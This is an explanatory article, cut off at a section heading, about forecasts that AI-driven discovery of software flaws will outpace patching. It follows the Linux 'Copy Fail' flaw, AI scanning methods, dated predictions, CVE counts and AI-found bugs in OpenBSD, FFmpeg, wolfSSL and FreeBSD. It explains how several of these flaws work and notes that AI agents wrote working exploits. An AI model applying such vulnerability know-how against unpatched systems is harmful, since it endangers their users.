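# Forecasts that AI will find software flaws faster than they can be fixed

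## What does the forecast claim, and how is a software flaw found and fixed?

Since 2025, many security researchers have forecast that artificial intelligence will find flaws in widely used software faster than people can fix them. These flaws, called vulnerabilities, are bugs (programming mistakes) that let someone do what the software should forbid, such as reading another user's files or taking over a machine. Software has always had vulnerabilities, and a fairly small number of skilled people have searched for them with the help of automatic tools. The forecast is based on new AI systems that do much of the searching without human help, including Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in April 2026.

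Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, counted at least 25 names for the forecast, from "Vulnpocalypse", which security insiders were using months before Mythos, to the more sober "vulnerability patch wave" of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. They also note that the year's count of disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 on 13 November 2026, more than double the 2025 total. Lindsey Cerkovnik, then an official at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, objected in August that a non-serious name makes a serious threat harder to act on. The names also combine several predictions that can come true separately. The easiest way to distinguish them is to follow a single flaw from beginning to end.

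### The life of one flaw

Copy Fail is a vulnerability in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on a large share of the world's servers. Anyone with an ordinary account on an affected machine could use it to take full control. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026), written for Theori, the security company that found the flaw, traces it to changes in three different years. In 2011 a developer added some encryption code that wrote temporary data in its caller's memory. This did no harm, because only the kernel called the code. In 2015 other changes let ordinary programs call the code and pass it the contents of files. This was still safe, because the code only read the area that held the files. In 2017 an optimisation merged the area for reading with the area for writing, so the code could now write its temporary data into the kernel's working copy of a file that the user had no right to alter.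 Each change was reasonable by itself, and nobody noticed what they did in combination.

The flaw stayed latent for the next nine years. It was present on practically every mainstream Linux system, but nobody is known to have found it. This is the earliest stage at which an attacker can exploit a flaw. An attacker who finds a latent flaw and keeps quiet holds a zero-day, a vulnerability for which no fix exists yet, and can use it until somebody else notices. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, cites an older measurement that found zero-day attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure. Google Threat Intelligence Group uses the term more narrowly, counting a flaw as a zero-day only if attackers used it before a patch was public. Its yearly totals therefore cannot be compared with an AI company's count of "zero-days" that its model found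 and nobody attacked.

Early in 2026, Taeyang Lee, a researcher at Theori, suspected that the place where file contents meet the kernel's encryption code was under-explored. Lee described this hunch in a few sentences to the company's AI scanning tool, which scanned the whole encryption subsystem in about an hour. Copy Fail was the most severe finding in its output. A finding is only a candidate until someone validates it, usually with a proof, which is an input or procedure that shows the flaw is real. Theori's proof was a full exploit, meaning a working method or program that uses the vulnerability, though a proof can be less than that.

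Theori reported the flaw privately to the kernel's security team on 23 March. A piece of software's maintainers, who may be volunteers, a project or a company, look after it and issue its fixes. They first triage a report, which means deciding whether it is real, how much it matters and who should deal with it. The kernel's maintainers acknowledged Theori's report on 24 March, had patches under review on 25 March, and put the fix into the main source code on 1 April, nine days after the report. Theori published the details on 29 April.

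In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes only after the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, often 90 days. Lbath and colleagues observe that the practice assumes that discoveries are rare, so a second party is unlikely to find the same flaw while the maintainer works on it. They cite an estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year, which comes to roughly 1.4% over 90 days. The 90-day custom looks reasonable only as long as that rate stays low, because rediscovery gives attackers another opening.

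Publishing the fix could reveal the flaw before users were protected. Linux is open source, so anybody could read the fix from 1 April, four weeks before Theori said anything publicly. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that an attacker can compare the code before and after a patch and work back to the flaw. Among the Firefox fixes they studied, a median of 19 days passed between the fix appearing in the public source code and the release of a version containing it, and most software takes longer.

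On 22 April the kernel project published a CVE record for Copy Fail. A CVE record is a public entry that identifies one disclosed vulnerability by a standard number, here CVE-2026-31431. The description in *CVE-2026-31431 Detail*, a page of the US government's vulnerability database, NVD, presents the fix as undoing an optimisation that had brought no benefit, and gives system administrators no reason to hurry. The severity rating was 7.8 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 and above is High and 9 and above is Critical, but this was also little help in judging urgency. Solar Designer, a moderator of a mailing list on open-source security, counted 168 kernel vulnerabilities that the kernel team had scored on the same Saturday, with ratings from 7.1 to 9.8, and called the result noise. In *CVE-2026-31431*, the kernel maintainer Greg KH (2026) replied that the scores should be the signal, and that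 the team's rules forbid it to warn anyone ahead of time unless it warns everyone. A separate score, which estimates the chance that attackers will use a given flaw in the next month, was 0.00007 on 23 April, according to GCVE (2026), another public database.

According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability Affecting Linux* (2026), CISA added Copy Fail to its KEV catalogue on 1 May, eight days after that estimate. The catalogue lists vulnerabilities that CISA knows attackers have used, so the time to exploit, counted from disclosure to the first known attack, was two days at most. In June, CISA (2026) made KEV listing one of four factors that US federal agencies must use to decide what to patch first.

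Hardly anyone runs the Linux kernel straight from its maintainers. People run a distribution, a packaged version of Linux from a supplier such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, and wait for the supplier to pass the fix on. Accounts differ on whether the suppliers had done so by then. Theori says on its website for the flaw, copy.fail, that it held its exploit back for a month while distributions prepared patches, and that the major distributions' patches were out. CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop* gives the same version. But *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026), an advisory published on 30 April by CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, lists no available fix for the affected versions of Ubuntu, Amazon Linux and SUSE, and gives Red Hat's status as unknown. The advisory is more specific, and it fits the kernel team's rule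 against early warnings. Infosecurity Magazine reported that most major distributions offered the fix soon afterwards.

Even then, a machine was safe only once its owner had installed the package and restarted. An N-day is a vulnerability that is public and has a fix but remains open on machines without that fix. The patch gap is the time between a fix's publication and its installation on a given machine, and for Copy Fail it had not ended on any server that nobody had rebooted. Within five days of the disclosure, hundreds more exploits appeared, most of them AI-written copies of the original. However, a researcher at the security firm Rapid7 told CyberScoop that an attacker must already have access to the machine, either legitimately or through another exploit.

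### How an AI agent searches code

Before AI, two kinds of automatic tool did most of the searching for flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and checks for crashes. A static analyser examines a program's code without running it. VentureBeat describes CodeQL, a well-known static analyser, as matching code against known patterns. Both kinds of tool produce long lists of possible flaws, many of them false, so human experts still had to check them and prove which were real.

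An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly uses tools to open files or run commands, looks at the results and decides what to do next. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting a program and its source code in a sealed environment with no internet connection and asking the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code and guesses what might go wrong. It then runs the program to test the guess, adding diagnostic code if needed, and starts again if the guess fails. It reports either no flaw or a flaw with a proof and instructions for reproducing it. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers have the model grade every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug, then start separate agents on separate files, beginning with the most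 likely. Another agent judges whether each reported flaw is real and worth attention. Professional human reviewers check the most serious findings again before they go to a maintainer.

A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that handles video for nearly every major service, shows how reading code can reveal flaws that fuzzing misses. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each part of the picture. In that table, the number 65,535 means "no owner". Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, but a frame built with 65,536 slices contains one numbered 65,535. The program then treats a non-existent neighbour as real and writes outside its memory. Fuzzers had been running on FFmpeg for years, but random changes to video files almost never produce such a frame. Someone who reads the code can notice that the slice counter has no limit while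 the table does, and build a file with enough slices to trigger the flaw. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers reorganised the code around it. Carlini and colleagues do not think the flaw is critical, and they doubt that anyone could easily make a working exploit from it.

Older tools would have struggled to find Copy Fail for different reasons. Triggering the flaw does not crash the kernel, so a fuzzer that looks for crashes would have had little to detect. A static analyser would have needed a rule for a combination of changes that nobody had thought of. Models can also search for flaws in other ways. Anthropic reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, looked at past fixes and searched for similar mistakes that nobody had corrected.

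An agent can miss flaws, so a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the code is sound, and another run over the same file may find one. People also still contribute to some discoveries. Mythos Preview found almost all its flaws without help after the initial request, but the idea behind Copy Fail came from Lee.

### Three meanings of "outpacing"

When people say that discovery will outpace repair, they may mean that maintainers will receive reports of flaws faster than they can fix the flaws, so the backlog (vulnerabilities reported and confirmed but not yet fixed) will keep growing. They may instead mean that attackers will find flaws faster than maintainers do, or that fixes will appear faster than users install them.

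Copy Fail supports only the claim about installing fixes. The maintainers produced a fix in nine days, and public accounts describe no attacks before the disclosure. But when attacks began, most of the machines that needed the fix did not yet have it.

A hypothetical example illustrates this independence. Suppose a small image library receives 30 valid reports a month, all from its maintainers' own AI scans, and the maintainers fix 20. The backlog grows by ten a month. Suppose also that attackers searching the same code find only flaws the maintainers have already fixed. The attackers are then not ahead of the maintainers, even though the backlog is growing. If the library is part of a browser that updates itself overnight, users also get the fixes quickly.

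Now suppose that the project hires more people and fixes all 30, so the backlog stops growing, but the library also runs inside hospital scanners that are updated only twice a year. Each published fix also reveals to attackers the flaw it repairs. By the time of each update, the scanners therefore have 180 published, unrepaired vulnerabilities, compared with 120 at the slower rate of fixing. Until they are updated, faster repair has made those machines less safe. An attacker who finds a flaw that no scan has caught can also exploit it before the maintainers know about it, however short their backlog.

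### The argument in five premises

Lbath and colleagues collected 503 published statements by AI companies, security firms, maintainers, government agencies and academics about how AI will affect software security, and reduced them to seven disputed questions. Stated as an argument, the forecast needs five premises, each of which could be false.

1. Finding flaws has become cheap. The price that counts is the price per confirmed vulnerability, with failed runs and human checking included. Carlini and colleagues give two figures for a search of the operating system OpenBSD: the run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be, and all thousand runs together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The premise would fall if the full price stayed close to that of a human expert's time. It would also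 fall if most AI reports were wrong, since the searchers would then merely have passed the cost of checking on to the maintainers.

2. Many latent flaws remain. Some practitioners expect the surge to end once AI has swept the existing code, and others argue that fixing bug by bug never gets to the end. Successive searches of the same code with better models would count against the premise if they brought up fewer and fewer serious flaws. So would frequent rediscovery, because searchers drawing on a small pool keep running into each other's finds. If this premise fails the flood is real but temporary.

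3. People set the limit on repair. Somebody has to understand the report, write the change, make sure that it breaks nothing else and release it, and somebody at the other end has to install it. Rushing has a price: in one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability. To refute the premise, fixes would have to keep rising in step with reports over a long period, presumably because AI wrote and tested patches that held up without a person going through each one.

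4. Attackers get the same tools. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, but other developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's control. A lead of years for the defenders' models over anything attackers can obtain would refute the premise, provided that defenders spent those years repairing what they found. Even if the premise holds, equal tools need not give equal results, because a maintainer can search new code before releasing it and an attacker usually cannot.

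5. Attackers use the flaws that stay open. An exploit alone does not make an attack; Xiao and colleagues list finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection among the other work. The premise would be in trouble if the stock of unfixed and uninstalled repairs kept climbing while the number of vulnerabilities under attack, and the time to exploit, stayed where they were. This is the hardest of the five to test. CISA lists a vulnerability only when it has reliable evidence of an attack, so a flat KEV count could mean that attackers are leaving the new flaws alone, or that nobody has caught them.

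## Who predicted that discovery would outrun repair, and by when?

None of the five premises includes a date, but several people who accept them have given one. The earliest clear deadline is from August 2025, when Heather Adkins, vice-president of security engineering at Google, and Gadi Evron, chief executive of the AI security company Knostic, posted a warning on LinkedIn titled *The AI Vulnerability Cataclysm is Coming* (Adkins and Evron, 2025). They wrote that the cataclysm was six months away, "but hopefully longer", and meant that AI could make exploitation so fast that cyber defence would break. Six months from the post was the end of February 2026, although Adkins introduced the post as thoughts on the next 12 months.

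They based the prediction mainly on three recent results. XBOW, an automated hacking system, had topped a leaderboard at HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for people who report flaws. Teams in a contest held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, had found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours, and their tools were now open source. Google's agent, Big Sleep, had found dozens more. These results concern finding flaws, but the prediction was about attacks, for which they had much less evidence, chiefly that a hacking group called APT28 was using language models in its operations. They also conceded that fuzzers and static analysers still outperformed many agents.

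In October 2025, Schneier, Adkins and Evron argued in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that AI agents now rivalled elite human hackers, but they set no deadline. Zero Day Clock's *The Collapse* quotes their warning of a possible "singularity event for cyber attackers". They called their scenarios speculations and acknowledged that AI attacks might not develop as they feared. Schneier is more definite about one step. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, he expects that AI will "soon" find flaws in commercial products without seeing their source code.

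Early in 2026 two researchers made narrower predictions about discovery itself, and the security newsletter Resilient Cyber (2026) quotes both. Thomas Ptacek, in the essay "Vulnerability Research Is Cooked", expected coding agents to transform exploit development "within the next few months". A large share of important vulnerability research, maybe most of it, would then consist of pointing an agent at source code and asking for zero-days. Ptacek argued that a shortage of expert attention had been protecting software. Researchers spent about a fifth of their time on computer science and the rest on slow puzzle-solving, which limited how much code they could examine. In his account, a language model already contains the documented classes of bug and the patterns of a great deal of source code, and anyone can have it work on the puzzles.

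The other prediction came from Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, who told the Unprompted conference that current models were already better vulnerability researchers than he was, and would probably be better than everyone within a year. He also estimated that this ability was doubling about every four months, which would make it eight times greater in a year.

### After Mythos

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, warnings began to focus on installing patches. Rich Mogull, writing on 8 April in Cloud Security Alliance's *Anthropic's Mythos Is Here*, argued that the "Vulnpocalypse" would happen in the patch gap. Mogull compared the moment to Y2K, the worldwide effort to repair software that could not handle dates after 1999. Unlike Y2K, the current effort has no fixed deadline. In May the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a "vulnerability patch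 wave", which was more advice on readiness than a forecast of when the wave would end.

Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, said in May that the last two kernel releases had contained about 20% more changes than usual, and described the bugs AI was finding as "short-term pain" with long-term benefits, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt*. Gaynor took the opposite view in July in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, comparing AI with the arrival of good fuzzers, which suddenly exposed flaws in almost any program that parsed complicated input. Gaynor wrote that people tend to assume flaws will keep turning up at the same rate as before, until a new technique proves them wrong.

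Adkins made a second prediction on 5 August 2026, a year after the first, in a conceptual chart posted on X. It shows a surge in discoveries that ends once maintainers have found and fixed the long-standing flaws in their code, a phase Adkins calls the "deep clean". This is much more hopeful than the earlier warning of a cataclysm, but the two are compatible because that warning was about the speed of attacks. Lbath and colleagues cite the same expectation from a report on the October summit of Linux maintainers. They also cite a 22 October post by Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, who expected things to get a lot worse before they got better.

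Critics including Shah (2026), in *can we stop with the vulnerability fear, uncertainty and doubt, please*, object to the tone of this debate, but the security executive Phil Venables had already tried to separate its good news from its bad. Venables (2026), in *The Vulnpocalypse*, published on 30 October, accepts Adkins's chart and adds a second, larger curve for deploying the fixes. This curve has a fatter tail, meaning that many machines will wait a very long time for a fix. Google can quickly push a fix everywhere it is needed, but other organisations have equipment that must be recertified after each change, or devices that are only sometimes online. Venables calls his position short-term pessimism and long-term optimism. If the deep clean succeeds, attackers who want to use software flaws will have to plant them, because too few will be left to find.

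In November, Torvalds and Clinton gave nearly opposite assessments. The Register reported on 9 November that Torvalds thought the worst might be over for Linux, and Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) repeats the story. The evidence was thin. The latest test version of the kernel was large, but partly because Torvalds had left some code out of the previous one. Five days later, Clinton warned that a "vulnerability tsunami" was "coming in just a few months", with too little time to patch critical infrastructure. Hendrix and Faler took this statement from The Express, a British newspaper, and did not see the original post.

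| Date | Who | Claim | Deadline | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | Adkins and Evron | AI could make exploitation fast enough to break cyber defence | End of Feb 2026, "hopefully longer" | XBOW, the DARPA contest, Big Sleep |
| Oct 2025 | Schneier and colleagues | Possible "singularity event" for attackers | — | Agents that rival elite hackers |
| Early 2026 | Ptacek | Agents transform exploit development and do much of the research | "Next few months" | Models end the shortage of expert attention |
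| Early 2026 | Carlini | Models better than every human researcher | Early 2027 | Ability doubling every four months |
| Apr 2026 | Mogull | Crisis in the deployment of fixes | — | Mythos Preview and slow patching |
| Jul 2026 | Gaynor | Fixing bug by bug will not end the surge | — | The earlier effect of fuzzers |
| Aug 2026 | Adkins | Surge in discoveries, then decline | Rough window only | A limited stock of old flaws |
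| 22 Oct 2026 | Clinton | Much worse before it gets better | Rough window only | As above |
| 30 Oct 2026 | Venables | Far cleaner code eventually, slow deployment meanwhile | — | Experience of large organisations |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Torvalds | Worst may be over for Linux | Already past | Size of kernel test versions |
| 14 Nov 2026 | Clinton | Too little time to patch critical infrastructure | "Just a few months", so early 2027 | None in the quoted statement |

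Evron's company sells AI security and Clinton's sells the models, so both benefit commercially when people take the threat seriously. That is a reason to examine their arguments closely, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### The numerical forecasts

Predicting how many CVE records will appear in a year is more modest and much easier to check. The best-known forecast comes from FIRST (2026), the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a non-profit association. On 11 February it predicted a median of 59,427 records for 2026, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026), FIRST built a new statistical model to reflect the range of possible outcomes. The model drew on past CVE records and on publication trends from NVD and MITRE, which runs the CVE list.

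This kind of method works well when next year resembles this one. BetaNews' *Record-breaking number of vulnerabilities predicted for 2025* (2025) reported that FIRST had forecast 41,000 to 50,000 records for 2025. The actual total was just over 48,000. The 2026 model did not predict a lasting jump. Its median for 2027 was 51,018, according to ITPro's *CVEs are set to top 50,000 this year, marking a record high* (2026), which was lower than its median for 2026.

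In June FIRST raised its 2026 forecast to about 66,000 CVEs. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) reports that disclosures up to the end of April had exceeded the earlier projection by 46.3%, or 6,420 records. Those figures imply that FIRST had expected only about 13,900 records in four months, which is too few for its February median of 59,427 for the year. They do fit a lower February forecast given in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026), with monthly figures that add up to 43,757 for the year. FIRST's update therefore seems to have measured the excess against this lower forecast. Disclosures were only slightly above the pace implied by the published median, because about 20,300 records in four months comes to roughly 61,000 in twelve.

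The large error came afterwards. Gamblin's revised total of 65,632, practically the same as FIRST's, rests on exponential smoothing, a method that estimates the current level of a series by giving recent months more weight than old ones. In its simplest form the rule is

new level = α × latest count + (1 − α) × previous level,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The forecast then carries that level forward, with a trend or a seasonal pattern if the forecaster includes one. Gamblin's projections for May to December all lie between 5,326 and 6,143 a month. The projection for October was 5,784, and Lbath and colleagues counted 16,949.

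The method treated the counts from the first months of the year as a new steady level, but they then rose much more steeply. Gamblin stated the assumption that the current pattern of publication would persist, but warned that totals could come in lower if GitHub finished adding old flaws to its database or the security firm VulnCheck stopped expanding its cataloguing. FIRST knew about the new tools. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) lists Mythos among the causes that FIRST gave for the increase. Knowing the cause did not help much, because past counts contained no information about how quickly more people would start using such tools.

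FIRST's February warning about uncertainty has proved more accurate than its June update. It called a total of 70,000 to 100,000 records "entirely possible" (Computer Weekly, 2026). When the count passed 100,000 on 13 November, it was still within the February forecast's 90% interval. At October's rate of about 550 records a day, the count will pass the interval's upper limit of 117,673 around the middle of December.

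In June, *Vulnerability Forecast Update* (2026) also advised software maintainers to prepare for double their workload, but expected the workload of people who patch live systems to stay steady until at least the end of the year. Suppliers were putting more fixes into each new version without releasing versions more often, and administrators install versions, not individual fixes. FIRST also distinguished the large number of disclosed flaws from the few that attackers use, which are the ones that might do damage. Its forecast of steady patching work may hold for many organisations, but not for all. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found.

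### A peak and a slow decline

Lbath and colleagues plot the monthly count of CVE records alongside a 7 November projection from CVEForecast, a site that uses machine learning to predict how many records will be published. They add their own scenario, in which the surge passes. It starts from the records that credit an AI system with the discovery. The number of these records grew by a factor of 8.8 a year between July 2025 and September 2026 (95% interval 5.3 to 14.8). It therefore doubled every 3.8 months, close to Carlini's four, although the count also depends on how many people use AI tools and how many of them credit the tools.

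In the scenario this growth slows to a peak, and the numbers then decline with a half-life of 10 to 24 months. If N is the monthly number at the peak and h the half-life in months, the number t months later is

N × 2^(−t/h).

Two years after the peak, monthly reports would have fallen to 19% of that level with the shorter half-life and 50% with the longer one. The total number of reports matters more to a maintainer than the monthly rate. Reports after the peak would total N × h / ln 2, or between 14 and 35 months of work at the peak rate. If reports had grown steadily by 8.8 times a year until the peak, the reports before it would amount to less than six months of such work. So even if Torvalds is right that Linux has passed its peak, most of the flaws in a surge of this shape would still be to come.

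The data don't determine the date of the peak. Lbath and colleagues placed it in the window when three practitioner forecasts (Adkins's chart, the maintainers summit report and Clinton's October post) expect the surge to end. They based the decline on what happened after fuzzing and systematic code audits were introduced. The scenario shows what those forecasts would mean in numbers, but it isn't independent support for them. CVE records were still rising in October.

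### Which predictions can events settle?

Adkins's chart, Torvalds's remarks and the scenario all describe a surge that will pass. A kernel developer quoted on LWN (2026), a Linux news site, more tentatively agrees, suspecting that people now report bugs faster than they introduce them and hoping this means that they are clearing an old backlog. Gaynor predicts a lasting overload unless developers change how they build software. Resilient Cyber also doubts that maintainers, many of them unpaid volunteers, can keep up. Venables and Anthropic expect defenders to come out ahead eventually. These positions are partly compatible, because a surge of discoveries in well-maintained code can pass while hospitals and power companies are still years behind in installing the fixes. Torvalds was discussing changes coming into the kernel, while Clinton was discussing the machines where fixes are finally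 installed.

Adkins and Evron's deadline is the only firm one that has passed. January 2026 had 4,302 new CVE records, only slightly above the monthly average for 2025, and public data on attacks show no sudden acceleration. If "breaks cyber defense" meant a general collapse, it did not happen by February. If it meant that AI was about to change the balance sharply, the forecast was a few months early, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. The wording allows both readings, and "could" and "hopefully longer" make the forecast compatible with almost any outcome.

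Ptacek's forecast did better, since the procedure Carlini and colleagues used for Mythos Preview, with its one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability, is very close to what the essay described. It is unknown whether such searches now make up "most" important research, because few CVE records list the tool used to find the flaw. Carlini's own prediction is due in early 2027, but testing it would require a contest between models and the best human researchers on the same code, as well as a unit for measuring the ability that is predicted to double.

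Clinton's November warning has a usable deadline but doesn't give a usable threshold. It would be testable if it specified a sector and the share of that sector's systems that would still lack fixes for known flaws by, say, April 2027. Torvalds's claim is easier to test because anyone can count the fixes in the next few kernel releases. Gaynor's and Venables's predictions have no dates, so supporters of either could say after several bad years that the stage they expect is still to come.

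Security Boulevard's *Breaking the Patch Sound Barrier Part 2* (2026) defines a "vulnerability apocalypse" as a rapid step increase in several quantities, including the number of vulnerabilities, the speed of exploit development and the volume of exploitation. The number of vulnerabilities has met any reasonable standard for a step increase. But the definition doesn't say how large the other increases must be, so two people could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the apocalypse had arrived.

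### The dispute over names

The names make this worse. Of the 25 that Hendrix and Faler collected, eight end in "-pocalypse", four end in "-geddon", and seven refer to natural disasters. Some describe a surge in patches, others a surge in flaws, and "breachpocalypse" describes a surge in successful break-ins, which may never happen. A reader who hears that the "patchpocalypse" has peaked could easily conclude that the danger of break-ins has peaked too.

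At the Black Hat conference in August, Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA recalled that a presenter at a listening session held by the CVE Program, which catalogues publicly disclosed software flaws, wanted to "kill the word 'vulnpocalypse'" because it was "just not accurate". Cerkovnik added that such words make the problem sound unsolvable. A similar word had reached Congress in June, when the head of a security firm told a House subcommittee that preventing "the bugpocalypse" required a new approach.

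Other critics worry that constant alarms will exhaust defenders. Between The Hacks' *Black October* (2026) accepts that some of that month's flaws were serious, but argues that the word "emergency" stops being useful when people apply it to every vulnerability. Shah, a security researcher who agrees that AI finds obscure and complex flaws, would reserve alarm for flaws like Log4Shell, React2Shell and WP2Shell, which attackers could exploit with few preconditions and did exploit on a mass scale. Several flaws that reached the mainstream press this autumn, including one in PHP and one in Java, needed patching but were largely impractical for mass attacks. Shah fears that defenders who have sat through too many false alarms will be slower to respond, a prediction that the next flaw like Log4Shell will test.

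## What flaws has AI found, and how serious are they?

Public reports of flaws found by AI began in 2024 with blog posts about single flaws and have grown to lists with thousands of entries. The longest lists come from companies that sell the models, so it matters who confirmed each finding and who rated its severity.

### From single flaws to long lists

Lbath and colleagues date the first zero-day reports from Google's agent Big Sleep to 2024. One concerned a memory error in SQLite, a small database engine built into most phones and web browsers. Google's researchers had given the agent a recent change to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related mistakes that nobody had fixed. SQLite's developers repaired the flaw before it reached an official release, so it never endangered ordinary users.

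In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan describes working alone in 2025 and finding a zero-day in the Linux kernel with OpenAI's commercial o3 model and no agent software. The flaw was in ksmbd, a part of the kernel that shares files over a network. Heelan had already found other bugs while auditing ksmbd, so a person had chosen a promising place for the model to look.

On 27 January 2026, the developers of OpenSSL, the library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, fixed twelve vulnerabilities. The security company AISLE had found all twelve with its AI system. The developers rated one High, one Moderate and ten Low. The next month, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source libraries. Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.6 Finds 500+ High-Severity Flaws in Open-Source Software* lists Ghostscript, OpenSC and CGIF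 among the affected libraries. Anthropic had validated the flaws itself, and maintainers had patched only some of them by the time of its report.

In April Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and browser. On 22 May *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update on the programme that gives selected organisations access to the model, provided the first large count with outside checking. Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and produced 23,019 candidates, of which it rated 6,202 High or Critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be real and at least High. Anthropic projected from this that the scan had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, assuming that the unexamined candidates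 are as likely to be real and serious as the examined ones.

By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidates from Mythos Preview and other Claude models on its public dashboard. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and found 6,009 valid, or 94.2%. This is good evidence that the flaws are not simply made up. But the rate may not hold for the five-sixths of candidates that the firms have not reviewed, because Anthropic sends them the findings that look most severe first.

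Mozilla's results are better confirmed, because Mozilla maintains Firefox and fixed what it found. It fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues write that they sent Mozilla 112 bugs from Opus 4.6 and that every one was real. If the Firefox 148 count and the 112 bugs describe the same work, at most a quarter of those bugs counted as vulnerabilities, and the rest were real but ordinary bugs.

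The largest set of results for one program is in OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November. It describes a single automated run over the Linux kernel that validated 948 flaws and drafted a patch for each. Like Copy Fail, all 948 give full control to someone with an ordinary account. In June, OpenAI's list for Linux contained only 24 exploits of this type, according to Anti-Abuse.

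Accounts differ on how many distinct flaws OpenAI started with. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), which repeats a report by Axios, says the model GPT-6 Cyber helped identify 1,724 flaws and exploit 948 of them. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) says the system reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and proposed fixes for 948 distinct ones. The other 776 could therefore be either flaws the system failed to exploit or repeats.

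| Date | System | Target | Findings | Who confirmed them | Severity | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Big Sleep | SQLite | 1 | SQLite's developers | — | — |
| Jan 2026 | AISLE | OpenSSL | 12 | OpenSSL's developers | 1 High, 1 Moderate, 10 Low | — |
| Feb 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Open-source libraries | Over 500 | Anthropic | High, by Anthropic's rating | — |
| Apr 2026 | Mythos Preview | OpenBSD | Several dozen | Anthropic | Worst one crashes the machine | Under $20,000 |
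| May 2026 | Mythos Preview | Over 1,000 open-source projects | 23,019 candidates | Mostly outside firms: 1,587 of 1,752 | 1,094 High or Critical | — |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview | Firefox 150 | 271 | Mozilla | — | — |
| Nov 2026 | Several Claude models | Open-source projects | 37,966 candidates | Outside firms: 6,009 of 6,376 | Mixed | — |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Linux kernel | 948 | OpenAI's automated system | Full control, for a user with an account | $1.2 million |

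### Three flaws in plain words

The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. It was in code that helps computers recover data lost in transit. A computer sends data over the internet in numbered pieces, the receiver can report which ranges have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range was plausible, but not the start. The missing check was usually harmless.

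A second mistake was in the code that updated the list. If one report closed the only remaining gap and also opened a new one, the code tried to attach the new gap to an entry it had just deleted, which crashed the system. This could happen only if the start of the range passed two contradictory tests, one for being lower than one number and another for being higher than a larger one. These numbers wrap round to zero after reaching their maximum, and OpenBSD's method of comparing them gave wrong results for implausible values. The missing check let such values through, so the start of the range could pass both tests.

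This flaw was serious because anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could crash it without an account, and crash it again after it restarted. But the attacker could not read its files or take control of it. Nobody had reported the flaw since developers added the code in 1998, but the mistakes behind it (a missing check, arithmetic that overflows and a reference to something already deleted) are familiar to any security researcher.

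Another flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices. When a program connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate that proves the site belongs to the bank. Mythos Preview found a way to forge certificates that wolfSSL would accept, so a fake site could pass as the real one, though an attacker would still have had to steer victims to it. Like Copy Fail, the flaw causes no crash for a fuzzer to detect. Anthropic lists it as Critical, and wolfSSL's developers have fixed it.

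A flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, came closest to the worst case. It affected a service for sharing files over a network, and it let attackers take full control of the server without logging in. Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit for it without human help.

### From a crash to a usable attack

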